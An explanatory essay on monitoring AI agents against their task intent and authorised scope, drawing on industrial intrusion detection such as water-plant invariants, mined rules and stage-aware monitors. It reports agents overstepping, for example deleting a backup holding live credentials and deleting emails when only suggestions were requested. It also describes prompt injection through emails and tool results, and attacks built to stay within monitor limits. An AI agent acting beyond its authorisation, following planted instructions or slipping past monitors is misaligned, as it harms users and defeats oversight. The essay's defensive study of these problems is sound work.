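# Judging AI agents' actions against their task and authorised scope: what carries over from industrial monitoring

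## Why a monitor needs to know what an action is for

Runtime monitoring uses a component called a monitor to examine a system's behaviour while the system runs, so that someone can stop a fault or an attack before it does much damage. Operators of industrial plants have relied on it for decades. Companies now need something similar for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating tools such as a shell, an email account or a database. In both settings, the monitor has to distinguish proper actions from improper ones, but an action alone often provides too little information to do so.

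At a water treatment plant, a pump that washes a filter might switch on, or someone who is not on shift might log in to the control system with a valid password. Either event could be routine or an attack, depending on whether the filter is due for a wash or whether the person has a reason to log in. Facts like these, which determine whether an action is proper, make up the operational context.

*Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yoong, Palleti and colleagues, 2020) describes a pump in Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant that researchers use for security experiments. The pump, P-602, pushes water through the plant's filter membranes to clean them. A wash starts every 30 minutes, and also whenever the pressure drop across the membranes passes a set threshold, which indicates clogging. Suppose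 a scheduled wash began at 10:00. The pump should start at 10:30, and it should also start at 10:41 if the membranes are clogged by then. If it starts at 10:41 with clean membranes, something is wrong, although the signal "P-602 on" is identical in all three cases.

### The Kansas login

On the evening of 27 March 2019 a former employee of a rural water district in Ellsworth County, Kansas, logged in to its treatment plant from his phone, shut down the plant's processes and turned off one of its filters. The district served more than 1,500 retail customers, according to the *Indictment* (2021) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which reconstructs the intrusion from public records, he used the utility's own remote desktop program, with credentials that several staff shared and that nobody had revoked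 when he left. He then opened the control software with a shared pass code. A customer service specialist at the utility said the attack had no effect on drinking water.

*Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, 2021) states that his duties included monitoring the plant after hours through the remote login system, until he resigned in January 2019. An evening login by the same man with the same password would have been ordinary work in 2018. This login differed from a proper one because he no longer worked there, which could not be seen from the hour or the program used. Idaho National Laboratory considered it unlikely that anyone would have flagged the access as malicious, because any of several authorised people might have been using the account.

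The laboratory's report lists signs that might have stood out, including the use of a personal phone and entries in the access logs, and rates most of them as easy to perceive. But someone can see a log entry without knowing that it is wrong. The phone would have looked odd only to someone who knew which devices current staff used, which is more context of the same sort. The shutdown was easier to recognise because nobody had scheduled it, but the intruder was already inside by then.

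### What the monitor receives

In a plant, sensors measure quantities such as the level of a tank or the flow in a pipe, and actuators such as pumps and motorised valves change them. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, connects the two. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes how a PLC at SWaT repeatedly runs its program, reading the latest sensor data and computing the signals to send to the actuators. SWaT's engineers divide the plant into six sections, each with its own PLC, and call these sections stages. An operating stage is a phase in time, such as filtering or washing the filter, rather than a section of the plant.

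Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* that the same sensor behaviour can be normal in one context and abnormal in another, because what is normal in a plant depends on actuator settings, the stage of the process and the controller's goal.

An agent acts through tool calls, each made up of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a file-deletion tool and a file path. The tool returns a result, the model chooses its next call, and this repeats until the model stops. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results in one run. A monitor for agents reads all or part of the trace and raises an alarm or blocks a call. Some calls have to be blocked early, because their effects may be permanent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, notes that sending an email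 or deleting a file can be difficult or impossible to reverse.

The dependence on context has a compact formal statement in *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents keep to stated limits under pressure to reach a goal. Let τ be a trace containing the tool calls a₁, …, a_N and their outputs, and let σ be the statement of what the agent may do. Each call receives a label y(a_k, τ, σ), equal to 1 if the call violates σ when read in the context of τ, and to 0 otherwise. The run counts as a violation if at least one call does:

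Y(τ, σ) = max over k of y(a_k, τ, σ).

The label depends on the call, the task and the authorised scope. In the benchmark, calls that count as violations under a scope statement are permitted when the task has none.

### Signatures, learned normality and specifications

Detection methods differ in what they compare behaviour with. Signature detection uses patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection uses a model of normal behaviour, usually learned from past data. Specification-based detection uses a written description of what is permitted, and raises an alarm at any departure from it.

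The Kansas login shows how much the choice of detector matters. A signature detector would have had nothing to match, because the password was valid and the program approved. Attack data are in any case scarce and soon out of date, as Woo and colleagues point out. An anomaly detector trained on the utility's records from 2018 might have done worse than nothing, because it would have learned that evening logins through this account were normal. A written rule that only current staff may log in would have caught him, but only if the monitor's staff list had been updated after he resigned. The utility had not changed its passwords after he left, so it might also have failed to update the list.

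The corresponding rule for the pump is that P-602 runs only during a wash. Engineers call a condition that holds in all normal operation an invariant, and a breach of it signals a fault or an attack. They can write invariants by hand or use software to derive them from operating data. An invariant that applies to only one operating stage can be stricter than one that has to hold at all times.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) applies this scheme to AI agents and places its own design closest to specification-based detection. The paper is conceptual and tests no detector, but it makes two distinctions that matter in practice. The first is that a tool call may succeed technically and still be unauthorised, as the Kansas login was even though the password worked. The second is that breaking the rules does not prove malice.

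Agents often overstep when no one is acting maliciously. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 286 tasks derived from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious injection (text planted in the agent's surroundings to misdirect it) and the other contained an ordinary pressure with no attacker behind it. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs under injection and in 23.5% under ordinary pressure. A detector built to recognise attackers would have found none in the ordinary-pressure versions, where agents overstepped more often.

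### Task intent and authorised scope

An agent's operational context consists largely of task intent and authorised scope. Task intent is what the user wants the request to achieve. Authorised scope is the set of actions, targets and data that the user and the deploying organisation have permitted for the task. An action can serve the intent and still fall outside the scope, because a person who asks for a result has not agreed to every way of producing it. An action can also be within scope without serving what the user wants.

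An action can serve the user's goal and still fall outside the authorised scope. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her inbox could be archived or deleted. The agent produces the list, but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. She loses nothing of value, and the deletions fit the spirit of her request. But she had asked only for suggestions, and the agent's ability to delete messages did not mean it was authorised to do so.

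Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two of the files were rubbish. A third was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four agent products they tried deleted it. They call this behaviour overeager because it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Their formal test requires that the action fall outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises, and that it either change something or read from a place marked in advance as sensitive.

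The opposite case, an action that is within scope but serves no goal, gets less attention because it seldom does harm. An agent that has permission to read a folder breaks no rule by reading it forty times without making progress. But the repetition is a sign that something is wrong, perhaps that the agent is confused, and a monitor that checks only permissions will miss it.

There are rough figures for how often agents complete a task but exceed their authorisation, or stay within it but fail the task. Zhang and colleagues attach to each task a contract (I, C, O), where I is the instruction, C the criteria for completing it and O the actions known to be unauthorised. They judge completion and overstepping independently. Their 6,864 runs divide as follows:

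| | Stayed in scope | Left the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 74.6% | 17.6% |
| Did not complete it | 6.3% | 1.5% |

Agents left the authorised scope in 19.1% of completed runs, so completing a task is poor evidence of good conduct. The tasks recreate situations in which agents are known to overstep, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. The rates may also be too low for those situations, because the judges looked only for the actions listed in O.

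Under OpenAI's rules, an agent and its user should share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The agent must seek approval before any out-of-scope action, even one that seems to be in the user's best interest. But users rarely spell any of this out. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of consent from otherwise identical prompts, the share of runs in which the coding agent Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. In ordinary use that statement is usually missing, so the monitor, like the agent, has to get the scope from another source.

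### Whose intent counts

The user is only one of the people whose wishes bear on an action. *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), a Microsoft proposal for corporate deployments, distinguishes four layers of intent: user intent (the task at hand), developer intent (the purpose the agent was built for), role-based intent (the agent's job in a particular organisation) and organisational intent (the organisation's policies and legal duties). When these conflict, organisational intent takes priority, followed by role-based, developer and user intent. An agent built to sort email must therefore not send replies or delete messages without explicit authorisation, even if the user asks it to.

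In another of their examples, a company deploys a travel assistant to help customers plan trips to France and forbids it to make bookings. If a customer asks it to book a hotel in Lyon, the intent is clear and a booking would fulfil it, but the booking would still be out of scope. On this account, the user supplies the goal and every layer can restrict how the assistant pursues it, so a monitor given only the user's request has only part of the context.

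Other companies' orders differ from Microsoft's. OpenAI also ranks developers above users, but puts its own basic rules above both. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) ranks Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy the model) and users roughly in that order of trust. The hierarchy is not strict, because users have some entitlements that operators cannot override. A monitor that always put company policy first would misjudge actions where that policy conflicts with one of these entitlements.

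There is more agreement about what cannot authorise an action. Both companies treat instructions inside an email, a web page or a tool's result as information, without authority of their own. *MobileGrail* (2026), a work on safeguards for agents that operate phones, gives the example of a hotel booking. If the user wants the hotel's address added to a calendar event, the agent may take the address from the booking confirmation. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not follow it, because found information can fill in a missing detail but cannot authorise a new operation. To apply this rule, a monitor needs a record of where each value in a call came from (its provenance).

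### False positives and misses

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of proper actions that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of improper actions that it lets through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them. The other 7 went beyond those goals, for example by telephoning the airport unasked or reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Suppose a monitor flags 2 of the 11 required actions and lets 3 of the 7 others pass. Its false positive rate is 2/11, or about 18%, and its miss rate is 3/7, or about 43%.

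The two figures need to be read together, because a monitor can avoid every miss by flagging everything and every false alarm by flagging nothing. Improper actions are also a far smaller proportion of ordinary work than of this scripted day, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Calculating either rate requires knowing which actions were proper. That was set by the script here, but in a real deployment it has to be determined from the task intent and the authorised scope.

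### The question and three candidate answers

Plant engineers give a monitor its context by writing down how the plant should behave or by mining rules from its records. It is unclear whether those methods also work for agents, whose context is a request in ordinary language and a set of permissions that may be unwritten. One option is to write the scope as a policy, a set of machine-checkable rules that allow or deny each tool call. Another is to mine the rules from traces of past runs, assuming that proper runs have enough in common. The third is to have a language model read the request alongside each proposed action and judge whether the request warrants the action.

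## How plant monitors encode context: written specifications, mined rules and operating stages

Security researchers wrote specifications for ordinary software before plant engineers did so for plants. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) describes a monitor for programs that run with an administrator's powers even when an ordinary user starts them. The program that changes users' passwords needs these powers because it edits a file that users aren't allowed to edit directly. An attacker who finds a flaw in such a program can use its powers.

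A signature detector recognises such an attack only if its makers already know the flaw, and these flaws are often subtle. A program's purpose is much easier to find out, so Ko's project wrote a specification for each program, based on its function, the system's security policy and general security concepts. The monitor compares the specification with the audit trail, the operating system's record of what the program did, and reports any departure. For instance, a specification might let the password program write to the password file but forbid it to start a command shell. The monitor would then catch an intruder who used the program to open a shell, whichever flaw the intruder had exploited. The prototype detected several known attacks as they happened. In 1997 Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt published a formal framework for writing such specifications.

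The approach suits these programs because each has a narrow job that somebody can describe in advance. Pumps and valves have narrow jobs too, and engineers have long written invariants for them by hand. *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts work from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the equipment and its control devices, and from facts such as how long a valve takes to open and how fast water flows through a pipe.

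Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, give a small example. Water enters a tank through valve MV101 and leaves through pump P101, and sensor LIT101 measures the level. The pump should run when this tank is high, a tank elsewhere in the system is low and a second valve is open:

LIT301 = Low, LIT101 = High, MV201 = open ⇒ P101 = on.

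They add that the inlet valve should open when the tank is low, but the rule printed for it is backwards: "LIT101 = High ⇒ MV101 = open". A monitor using the printed rule would raise an alarm whenever the valve correctly closed on a full tank, and would raise none while an attacker held the valve open until the tank overflowed. The correct rule begins "LIT101 = Low". This is presumably a misprint, but someone typing rules into a monitor can make the same mistake. Feng and colleagues say that writing invariants by hand is costly and error-prone, and that engineers are likely to find only a small part of the full set.

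### Specifications from device documents

A large site may have hundreds of devices from many manufacturers, and writing a specification for each would take a very long time. Caselli, Zambon and colleagues (2016), in *Specification Mining for Intrusion Detection in Networked Control Systems*, observed that manufacturers and operators had already documented much of the information needed. They studied networks that control heating, ventilation and lighting in large buildings through a protocol called BACnet. Under the BACnet standard, each device should come with a conformance statement that lists the device's types of data object, the properties of each object and the commands the device accepts. Operators may also keep configuration files that list each value's permitted range.

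The monitoring software first analyses network traffic to identify the devices and their models. It then searches the web for the matching conformance statements and reads any configuration files the operator supplies. It uses these documents to fill in three rule templates. A type rule lists the objects and properties a device may use, a value rule sets the range for a value, and a method rule lists the permitted commands and the properties that other devices may change. At the University of Twente, for example, a configuration file limits one controller's "Analog Value 171" to between 0 and 100, so the monitor raises an alarm for any value outside that range.

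Caselli and colleagues ran the system for more than two months at Twente and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Within a few hours it had identified 445 of the 453 devices, and it found conformance statements for all but three of those. It had far fewer value rules than rules of other kinds, because the operators shared only ten configuration files. The researchers found no sign of an attack in the traffic, but the monitor raised 237 distinct alerts:

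- 234 concerned properties that did not appear in a device's documents. In most of these cases another device had asked for a property that did not exist.
- Two concerned an undocumented object in a pair of Siemens controllers, which the manufacturer used to gather information about its own equipment.
- One concerned a change to a property that the documents described as read-only. An operator had made a mistake while configuring the controller, and the controller had accepted the change.

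The paper reports zero false positives, but it counts an alert as correct if it matches a real departure from the documents, whether or not the action was improper. As the paper acknowledges, a device may ask another for a property the other lacks, and the resulting error message is normal and harmless. Many of the alerts therefore flagged proper actions and were, in that sense, false positives. They still had some value, since the operators' own screens had shown none of these mismatches and the university asked to keep the system running.

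All these rules describe what a device can do at any time and don't account for what the building is currently doing. A value of 90 for "Analog Value 171" is therefore acceptable whether or not the building currently needs it. Caselli and colleagues accept that their monitor will miss any attack that stays within the documented limits.

### Turning a plant's records into conditions

Feng and colleagues took their rules from operating data instead. Their software reads a log of every sensor reading and actuator state, recorded once per second, and looks for relationships that never fail. It adapts association rule mining, which shops use to find products that customers buy together, to find conditions that hold in the same second. The method assumes that no attack took place while the plant recorded the log.

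The software first turns the log into true-or-false conditions, which the paper calls predicates. This is easy for an actuator, because the conditions can be "pump on" and "pump off". A sensor reading can take many values, so the software needs a small set of conditions that matter for control, which it finds in two ways.

One way is to look at how much a reading changes from one second to the next. The level in a tank rises at roughly one rate when only the inlet is open, falls at another when only the outlet pump runs, and barely moves when both are shut. Feng and colleagues assume that K hidden control states lie behind these rates, and that each produces changes scattered around its own average:

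Δxₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ = μₖ + εₖ, where εₖ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σₖ².

Together, the changes then form a Gaussian mixture, or several overlapping bell curves. The software fits mixtures with different numbers of curves and keeps the one with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Each curve becomes a predicate, which is true in a given second if the change most probably came from that curve. A later change counts as an outlier if it fits none of the curves as well as the training data did.

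The other way relies on the fact that controllers usually switch an actuator when a reading reaches some critical value. The software collects every second in which a particular switch occurred, such as the inlet valve opening. For each sensor, it then fits a linear equation that predicts the reading at those moments from the other sensors. Fitting pushes the coefficients of irrelevant sensors to zero, so the equation may shrink to a single number, such as the tank level at which the valve always opens. If the prediction is within a small margin of the true reading every time the switch occurred, the software treats the equation as the trigger. It then creates one predicate for readings below the critical value and one for readings above it.

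### Support, confidence and tuning

With the predicates in place, every second of the log becomes a list of the conditions that held in it. The support σ(X) of a set of conditions X is the share of seconds in which all of them held. A rule X ⇒ Y states that whenever the conditions in X hold, those in Y hold too. Its confidence is

σ(X ∪ Y) / σ(X),

the share of the seconds satisfying X that also satisfied Y. Feng and colleagues keep a rule only if its confidence is exactly 1, so that the log contains no exception.

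This test alone would let in many coincidences. If a condition held for two seconds in a week, almost anything else that was true in both seconds would appear to follow from it. The software therefore also requires that

σ(X ∪ Y) > max(γ · σ(rarest condition in the rule), θ).

Every rule must have support of at least θ. The other part of the threshold adjusts to each rule, because a rule can never have more support than its rarest condition. If a pump runs 5% of the time, no rule containing "pump on" can have support above 0.05, so a threshold suited to conditions that nearly always hold would be too strict for such rules. The software also drops any rule that a fuller rule with the same support makes redundant.

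Lower values of γ and θ produce more rules that an attack could break, but also more coincidental rules that will cause false alarms. To choose the values, the software mines a set of rules at each of many settings and tests every set on a separate, attack-free part of the log, where any alarm must be false. It picks the setting that produces the most rules while keeping false alarms below a chosen limit and the time to check each row below one second. The whole procedure needs no examples of attacks.

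### Mined rules against written ones

Feng and colleagues tested the method on SWaT and on WADI, a small working model of a city's water distribution network. Their strict setting allowed false alarms in at most 0.01% of validation seconds, and their looser setting allowed 0.1%. The written rules came from the plants' designs. The false positive rate below is the share of normal seconds in the test period that the rules flagged.

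| Testbed | Rules | Number of rules | Attack types detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water distribution | Written | 22 | 14 of 15 | 0.60% |
| Water distribution | Mined, strict | 3,259 | 14 of 15 | 0.02% |
| Water distribution | Mined, looser | 45,847 | 15 of 15 | 0.21% |
| Water treatment | Written | 38 | 18 of 36 | 0.51% |
| Water treatment | Mined, strict | 5,805 | 19 of 36 | 0.03% |
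| Water treatment | Mined, looser | 17,737 | 33 of 36 | 0.12% |

At the strict setting, the mined rules detected hardly more than the written ones but had far fewer false alarms. The looser setting made a large difference in the treatment plant, where the mined rules detected 15 more attack types than the written rules, with less than a quarter of the false positive rate.

An attack type counts as detected here if the monitor flagged a larger share of its seconds than the monitor's overall false positive rate. This is a generous definition, since at a false positive rate of 0.12%, a ten-minute attack would count after a single flagged second. But the mined rules' advantage doesn't depend on it. When Feng and colleagues tried a threshold five times as high, the mined rules in the treatment plant still detected 31 of the 36 attack types, against 15 for the written rules. The mined rules also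 flagged more of an attack type's duration, 49% on average compared with 30%, though they still missed about half.

Some of the gain came from more accurate limits. One written rule for the distribution network required a valve to be shut whenever a tank level was below 60, and caused 55 false positives. The mined version put the limit at about 59.04 and caused none. A limit taken from the log already allows for sensor noise, which an engineer's round number does not.

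Other gains came from relationships that nobody had written down. No written rule could detect an attack on two pumps in the distribution network. A mined rule that required two pumps to be off whenever a third was off flagged 95% of the seconds during that attack, with no false positives. In the treatment plant, about 65% of the mined rules linked sections that are not next to each other, while the written rules covered only single sections and their neighbours.

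The method has limits that more computing won't remove. If the log covers only part of the plant's normal operation, the rules will flag the rest as an attack. Feng and colleagues got no trigger predicates for some switches, which depend on readings in ways that a linear equation cannot capture.

Later detection figures for SWaT are lower. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, mined a handful of physical relations, such as a tank's level changing by the difference between inflow and outflow. Five of these detected 12 of the 35 attacks on the plant, and nine detected 20. They also cite an audit in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. These results don't refute the earlier ones, because a few physical relations cover much less than 17,737 association rules. But Nijsse and colleagues attribute the low figures to a limit on every mined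 rule, which can relate only quantities that the plant's instruments measure.

### What happens to a stage that is rare

The support requirement could be a problem for context in particular, because many operating stages take up little of a plant's time. The pump P-602 at SWaT, which should run only during a filter wash, is a good test. Suppose that washing fills 5% of the log, and that the pump runs throughout every wash and at no other time. This example uses the looser setting for the treatment plant, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.08.

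The rule is most naturally written as "pump on ⇒ washing". Its confidence is 1, but its support is only 0.05 because both conditions hold only during washes. The support threshold is max(0.9 × 0.05, 0.08) = 0.08, so the software discards the rule.

The rule has an equivalent form, "not washing ⇒ pump off". The pump running outside a wash breaks both versions. But "not washing" and "pump off" hold together for 95% of the log, so this version's support is 0.95. That exceeds the new threshold, max(0.9 × 0.95, 0.08) = 0.855, so the rule passes. The monitor can still detect the same violation, provided that the log records washing as either true or false.

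Rule mining can miss a rare stage if the log records more than two stages. Suppose a plant spends 92% of its time filtering, 5% washing and 3% draining. The software creates one predicate for each state that a variable takes, so it has no predicate for "not washing", which would cover both filtering and draining. It can keep "filtering ⇒ pump off", which has support of 0.92, but it drops "draining ⇒ pump off" because support of 0.03 is too low. An attacker who starts the pump while the filter drains then breaks no rule about the stage.

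A more basic difficulty is that either version of the rule needs the log to record washing. Feng and colleagues mined sensor readings and actuator states, but the controller tracks the stage internally, so their software could detect washing only through its effects, such as valve positions. It might well fail to find a trigger for washing, because its search requires an equation that fits every pump start. A timer starts some washes and clogging starts others, so the pressure when the pump starts varies from wash to wash.

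These rules also cannot refer to the time since the last wash, because they connect conditions within a single second. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by dividing the readings into short segments and describing each segment by its own trend and average level and those of the segment before it. A rule can then depend on what has just happened, but not on a timer that started half an hour ago.

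### Taking the stage from the controller's program

The controller must track the current stage to run the plant, so its program is an obvious place to look for stage information. *SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, combines the program with operating data to produce state-aware invariants, which apply only in a named stage.

Their main example is a miniature factory in which a robot with a vacuum gripper picks up workpieces, takes them to a tag reader and puts them in a warehouse. The delivery has eight stages, and the robot may move horizontally in only three of them:

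| Stage | What the robot does | When the horizontal motor should run |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Moves to the input station | Target 30, position 0–14 |
| S2 | Picks up the workpiece | Never |
| S3 | Moves horizontally and turns towards the tag reader | Target 900, position 0–884 |
| S4 | Moves vertically to the tag reader | Never |
| S5 | Has the tag read | Never |
| S6 | Turns towards the warehouse | Never |
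| S7 | Moves horizontally and vertically to the warehouse | Target 600, position 0–584 |
| S8 | Drops the workpiece | Never |

(The paper's own table has the values for S3 and S7 the other way round. Its text puts the tag reader at 900 and the warehouse at 600.)

A miner that ignores the stages has to merge the values from every stage into one rule, which allows the horizontal motor to run with any target from 30 to 900 and any position from 0 to 884. An attacker can therefore start the motor in S6, when the robot should only be turning, and drive the robot into the warehouse without leaving the permitted ranges. The state-aware rule for S6 requires the motor to stay off.

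SAIN builds such rules in four steps.

1. It reads the controller's program and finds the stages. Programs for these controllers usually have a separate block of code for each stage, and a variable that determines which block runs. By tracing which variables affect which others, SAIN works out the conditions for moving from one stage to the next.
2. It writes templates for the rules of each stage. A template might state that the horizontal motor runs while the position is between two limits, and leave the limits blank. Other templates cover the moves between stages. The robot may go from S3 to S4, for example, only when it has reached the tag reader's horizontal position and angle and both motors have stopped.
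3. It splits the operating data wherever the conditions for a change of stage are met, and collects the pieces that belong to each stage. A data-mining tool then fills in the limits for each stage from that stage's data alone.
4. It places a monitor in the software that runs the controller's program. When a request to change a variable arrives from outside, for instance from an operator's screen, the monitor identifies the current stage and checks the rules for it. If the request would break one, the monitor refuses it and alerts the operator.

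Splitting the data by stage also deals with rare stages. Even if washing takes up only 5% of the whole log, "pump on" has a support of 1 in the washing data. Likewise, the 3% of the log in which the filter drains becomes a separate dataset, from which the miner can learn that the pump stays off.

Tighter limits help against slow attacks. In one test the attacker raised the robot's reported angle by about 2 units per controller cycle, which is close to its normal rate of change. The limit for S1 is 30, and SAIN raised an alarm when the value reached 30.1. The angle can legitimately reach 5,350 over the whole delivery, so a rule without stages would have allowed the attack to run much longer. In another test the attacker kept changing the robot's vertical speed so that the workpiece would swing and fall. The speeds stayed between 500 and 800, which is normal for the plant as a whole, and the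 trip took its usual ten seconds. The speed limits for that stage could detect this attack, but a plant-wide range or a timing rule could not.

Abbas and colleagues used two days of normal data to set the limits, eight more days to look for false alarms and another two for attacks. They ran 15 attacks on the factory and two on a simulated chemical plant. They compared SAIN with Feng and colleagues' method and with VetPLC, which mines rules about the timing of events.

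| | SAIN | Rules mined without stages | Timing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 17 of 17 | 5 of 17 | 6 of 17 |
| False positives, factory | 2% | 51% | 25% |
| False positives, chemical plant | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The paper gives SAIN's average false positive rate as 2% of proper requests to change a variable, which isn't comparable with the per-second rates that Feng and colleagues reported. In the factory, SAIN checked an average of five rules per request, compared with 134 for the rules mined without stages. It lengthened the controller's cycle from 36 to about 37 milliseconds.

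The comparison probably overstates SAIN's advantage. Abbas and colleagues designed many of the attacks to stay within plant-wide limits, where the other methods are weak. They also wrote their own versions of those methods, and the figure of 51% is hard to reconcile with the method that Feng and colleagues describe. Abbas and colleagues attribute the figure mainly to relationships that hold in some stages and fail in others. But a rule that fails in a normal stage has a confidence below 1, so the original method would have discarded it if the log covered that stage. Tuning on attack-free data should have removed many of the remaining bad rules. The reimplementation may therefore produce more false positives than the original. The case for stages doesn't depend on that figure, because the collision in S6 breaks no plant-wide range, however well the range is mined.

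SAIN's own false alarms come from limits that are too tight, because splitting the data by stage leaves fewer examples from which to learn how much normal behaviour varies in each stage. Stages seem to matter less in some systems than in others, since the rules mined without them raised few false alarms in the chemical plant.

SAIN depends on the controller's program being correct. It derives its rules from that program, so it would enforce a programming mistake as if it were a requirement. Engineers have to generate the rules again if they change the program, though Abbas and colleagues point out that such changes are rare in industry. The method also assumes that the attacker works from outside the controller and cannot tamper with its firmware or with the physical sensors and actuators.

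The filter wash at SWaT illustrates the second assumption, although Abbas and colleagues did not test SAIN there. The program that starts a wash must contain both reasons for starting one, so a rule drawn from it could distinguish a wash that is due from one that is not. But an attacker who falsified the pressure reading at the sensor could make the controller start a needless wash, and the monitor would classify that wash as due.

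### Rules that a language model proposes and data test

SAIN needs the controller's program, which a manufacturer may not release. Plants nearly always have manuals, which contain information missing from logs and lists of device capabilities, such as which pipe feeds which tank. *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) had language models read the manuals for SWaT and WADI and propose invariants.

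The prompt asks the model to compile a glossary of the plant's devices, summarise each process, group the measurements that some physical law might connect and then write an equation for each group. The model must give its source in the document and check that the units agree. It leaves the coefficients blank. For a tank at SWaT it might propose

d/dt(LIT101) = C₁ · FIT101 − C₂ · FIT201,

which states that the level changes with the flow in minus the flow out. The model has not seen any operating data at this point, and it may invent relationships that sound plausible. The software therefore tests each equation on data from normal operation. It scores how strongly the two sides depend on each other, sorts the scores into a high and a low group, and sets the cut-off midway between the two averages. Five language models produced 80 distinct proposals for SWaT, of which 38 survived, and 74 for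 WADI, of which 12 survived.

The monitor detects attacks by fitting each surviving equation to a moving window of 10 to 65 minutes of data. Slow changes in the plant alter the coefficients without making the fit worse. If an attacker starts falsifying a reading partway through the window, no single set of coefficients fits the data both before and after that point, and the error jumps.

Abshari and colleagues report that the method detected 29 of 36 attacks at SWaT and 13 of 15 at WADI with no false alarms. They counted an entire period of alarm as correct if any part of it overlapped with an attack, and the 22 alarm periods at SWaT lasted 21 minutes on average. But measured second by second, only about 42% of the flagged time at either plant fell within an attack, and the false positive rate at SWaT was 4.1%, compared with 0.12% for the looser mined rules of Feng and colleagues. Many of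 the errors came just after an attack, while the window still contained falsified data, and an operator would probably treat those as part of the same incident. Even when Abshari and colleagues did not count these as errors, 22% of the flagged seconds at WADI were still false.

The equations cannot represent an operating stage, and the data test can reject relationships that matter only occasionally. For example, it rejected a proposal that the reading of a flow meter, FIT601, is proportional to whether P-602, the pump that washes the filter, is running. One would expect this of a meter on the pump's own pipe, but the equation scored 0.12, far below the cut-off of about 0.38. The paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that the pump runs so seldom that normal data contain little evidence of what happens when it does.

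## The case for writing an agent's scope as enforceable rules

The most direct way to give an agent's monitor context is to write the agent's authorised scope as a policy, as plant engineers do for pumps, and have ordinary software check each tool call against it.

The main argument for enforceable rules is that a program can check an agent's action without interpreting what the agent has read. Instructions planted in an email can mislead both the agent that opens it and a second model that watches the agent, but the program only compares the tool's name and arguments with a list. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, therefore want enforcement that holds however the agent's model reasons, even under an attacker's influence. The program also gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same call under the same policy, which a model may not.

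People can also read the rules in advance, and find the faulty one if something goes wrong. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) argues that every bypass of a rule-based monitor has a specific cause that engineers can fix for good, whereas a prompted monitor may still fail on similar inputs after they reword its prompt.

An enforceable rule can still be wrong, and a monitor that applies a wrong rule gives the same wrong verdict every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for vetting agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

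### From fixed rules to a policy for each request

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which people write rules for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. If a user tells the agent to send $100 to her son Bob, the payment goes through, but if the agent picks a colleague called Bob, it has to ask her first. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a different action or make the agent's model re-examine its plan.

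The check is a short program that can read the request and the trace, but a developer writes the rule once and it applies to every task. This works well when the action itself is dangerous. One rule for a household robot stops it from pouring liquid on anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, so it can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. That rule alone dealt with 96 of 250 hazardous scenarios. With the full set of rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks and completed 54.3% of the safe ones, compared with 58.6% without rules. The checks took under three milliseconds on average. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards, so the test shows that their rule language can express such rules, but not that developers would have foreseen the hazards.

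The rule about pouring applies whatever the user requested, because hardly any user would want water poured on a laptop. But sending an email is proper if the user asked the agent to update Alice, and suspicious if the user asked only for an inbox summary. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy permissive enough for every task won't stop attacks, while one that fits a single task is too restrictive for the others.

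In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed having a language model write a new policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, gives the model the request, the tools' documentation, example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as usernames, email addresses and file names. The model doesn't see the contents of emails or files, so text planted there cannot influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

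In one example, a user called Alice makes the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The resulting policy forbids deleting email. It permits sending email only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It also gives a reason for each rule so that a person can check the rule. The subject-line rule is a guess about what Alice meant. If an urgent message has the subject "Server down", the agent cannot send a reply under that subject.

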